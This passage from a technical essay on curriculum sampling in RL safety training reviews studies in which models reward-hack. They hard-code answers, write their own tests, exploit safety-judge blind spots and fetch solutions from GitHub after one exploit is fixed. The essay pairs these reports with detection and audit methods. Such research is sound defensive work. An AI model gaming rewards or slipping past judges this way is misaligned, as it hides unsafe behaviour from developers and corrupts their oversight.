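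The evidence on noise is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most tasks are mathematical. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards, so results from Qwen may overstate how much error other models can tolerate.

### Why weak categories are easier to exploit

An agent can exploit an error only if something in its output makes the error more likely, which rules out random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

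The last result matters for sampling by failure because a trick spreads when it earns more reward than an honest attempt. The same flaw in the judge could therefore be harmless in a strong category but very rewarding to exploit in a weak one. A trick that works half the time would lower the agent's reward in category A, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, but would earn five times as much as honest attempts in category C, where they pass 10% of the time.

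Failure-proportional sampling also gives the agent more chances to find the trick in C. Suppose the trick appears by chance in one of every 1,000 episodes of C. With 256 episodes per update, an even mixture gives C about 51, so the trick would first appear after about 20 updates on average. Failure-proportional sampling gives C about 78, which reduces the average to about 13 updates. If the other seven attempts in the group failed, GRPO gives the episode with the trick an advantage of +2.6.

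In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how training choices affect when such exploits appear. They did 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its own code, and the other let it hard-code answers to examples in the prompt. They recorded the onset of hacking, meaning the first update at which at least half of all attempts used the loophole.

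The onset depended on more than how often the model hacked before training. It came earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that few honest attempts succeed once training reaches the hard problems, so hacks have little competition. Making more attempts at each problem could also bring the onset forward, because the model was more likely to stumble on a rare hack.

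They then built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, how often the model answers correctly, hacks or does neither. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they used it to predict hacking in a 4-billion-parameter version trained with different settings. It predicted the median onset of hacking with an error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%.

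Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four promising orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four simpler ones, and the model wrote slightly more correct code before hacking took over. One of the simpler orderings put the problems most prone to hacking first, which may exaggerate the gain.

They fixed these orders before training, so the results don't directly test a sampler that responds to failures. But failure-proportional sampling also shifts practice towards hard problems as the agent improves, and on those problems the agent has the fewest legitimate successes for training to reinforce instead of an exploit.

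Not every leak leads to exploitation. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The false passes didn't become more common over 800 updates, so the model apparently didn't learn to produce them. A leak of this size would still distort a sampler a little. If a category's true pass rate were 0.60 and its judged rate 0.68, its failure weight would be a fifth too low.

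### A safety judge with a blind spot

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looked for exploitation of a judge in safety training. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a chat response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors therefore made the model being judged look safer than it was.

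They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one minus Jev's probability of harm as the reward for harmful prompts. A second model measured the remaining harm without affecting training. According to this second model, the harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. But the harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of what remained.

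The form of the reward also mattered. When Lee and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model a full reward for any response with a probability of harm below one half and no reward otherwise, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. This may be because a pass/fail reward gives the model no further incentive to make a response safer once it passes, whereas a reward based on the probability does. However, two runs on one model are limited evidence.

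Samplers need pass rates, but the reward doesn't have to be a pass/fail verdict. The trainer could use the judge's probability of a pass as the reward, and the sampler could use the average of that probability as the pass rate. This wouldn't remove the judge's blind spot. If the true rate of harm in a category has fallen to 4% and half of that harm is in the blind spot, the measured rate is 2%, and failure-proportional sampling gives the category half the weight it should have.

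Lee and colleagues tested single responses to prompts, so a judge with access to an agent's tool calls might miss different failures. But their results show that training can reduce overall harm while making the failure rate measured by the judge a less reliable measure of the remaining harm.

### Proving that a scenario can be passed

As in robot navigation, the best protection against D is to confirm before training that every scenario has a solution. Here, a solution is a safe sequence of tool calls that the judge passes.

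The developer also needs an unsafe episode that the judge should fail, because a judge that passes everything would get every safe episode right. A coin-tossing judge like E's would get five pairs of safe and unsafe episodes all right only about once in 1,000 tries. With 20 safe and 20 unsafe episodes from a category, a developer could estimate J with a standard error of about 0.1 if its true value is 0.8. Doing this for five categories takes 200 labelled episodes, fewer than one update uses in the running example.

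*Avalon-M1* also recommends running trivial policies, such as one that always gives an empty or constant answer, and checking that they score close to zero. For safety scenarios, a developer could test an agent that refuses everything, one that does nothing and one that asks for confirmation before every action. Each will rightly pass some scenarios, but none should do well across a category that includes legitimate requests.

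Rajan's results show why the developer must run these checks instead of asking a language model whether a scenario works. When a language model wrote new tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests also failed the correct patch. Adding such tests to a scenario would turn it into a case of D. A language-model judge also reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

Checks before training won't catch a trick like F's unless someone has already thought of it. A developer can have a strong model search for tricks first, but as Rajan's two attackers show, a stronger agent may find others later.

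### Floors, caps and confidence bounds

With a sampling floor of 5%, F would still supply about 13 episodes per update after its judged failure rate has fallen to 0.02. Those episodes are useful for inspection, but the judge would reward the trick in them, so training on them may be harmful until someone corrects the judge.

A cap limits a broken category's share of the draw, but it limits a weak category's share in the same way. In the five-category example, a cap of 25% under failure-proportional sampling would reduce D from 34% to 25% and C from 31% to 25%. Redistributing the rest in proportion to failure would raise E from 17% to 24%. The cap would therefore take episodes from the weakest working category and give some of them to E, whose judge gives random verdicts.

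A pass rate measured over 32 episodes is noisy, so a sampler can use confidence bounds to change a category's share only when the evidence is strong. More episodes reduce this noise but don't correct the judge's errors. Running 1,000 episodes of D would make it almost certain that the measured pass rate is close to zero, but would give no evidence about whether the agent or the judge is at fault.

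### A second judge with the same mistakes

A second language-model judge may miss the same episodes as the first. Lee and colleagues found that two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three. They also tested language-model judges on ten responses from late in training that had been confidently passed but that people had labelled harmful. The judges, including frontier models, caught at most one of the ten.

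The choice of episodes to send to the second judge also matters. Lee and colleagues sent it only the cases where Jev was uncertain, so it never checked Jev's confident mistakes. A stricter confidence threshold reduced the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently missed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but raised the share of all responses sent to the second judge from 19.4% to 63%. Checking a random sample of confident passes would send it fewer responses and would at least give an estimate of how many harmful responses Jev confidently misses.

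Even a perfect second judge has to intervene often. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker at every tenth update turned a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required a correct checker at every second update, though the model kept producing the trigger.

A different type of check may help more than another language model. In F, a program could search the tool log for the identity lookup, so a false claim in the agent's reply wouldn't affect the result. This works only for risks that leave a clear trace in the log or the sandbox.

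### When to read the episodes

A developer can use the sampler's records to decide which categories to check. If a category has had no passes in 100 episodes, its true pass rate is probably very low, since even a rate of 0.05 would produce 100 straight failures only 0.6% of the time. In the running example, D would reach 100 episodes within two updates. The trainer could then stop raising D's share until someone has checked the scenario and the judge.

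After a sudden rise, the developer should read episodes that passed. At the end of the exploit in F, 59% of the passed episodes are unsafe, so someone who read five at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. A small blind spot is much harder to find. If 2% of passed episodes are unsafe, someone would have to read about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one.

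*Avalon-M1* describes audit rounds run every one to three days. Its developers looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning credit. They also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did. These checks would also suit safety training, because a category whose reward the agent is exploiting can look like the one it handles best.

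Fixing one exploit may lead the agent to another. After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed the solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code from GitHub instead. Their average score was 0.58, compared with 0.05 in the other sessions. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem with language-model judges. Training a judge on known tricks cut its average number of false passes from 655 to 42 and prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found tricks that fooled judges trained this way 8.75% to 31% of the time.

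A developer who changes the judge should therefore test it again and recompute the sampler's records. Lee and colleagues spent 14 cents rescoring 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev, and found that 29 confident misses remained. Recomputing is especially important for a learning-progress sampler. If a repair to the judge lowered F's judged pass rate from 0.98 to its true value of 0.40, the sampler would treat the drop as severe forgetting and give F most of the draw. Rescoring old episodes with the new judge would remove the false drop.
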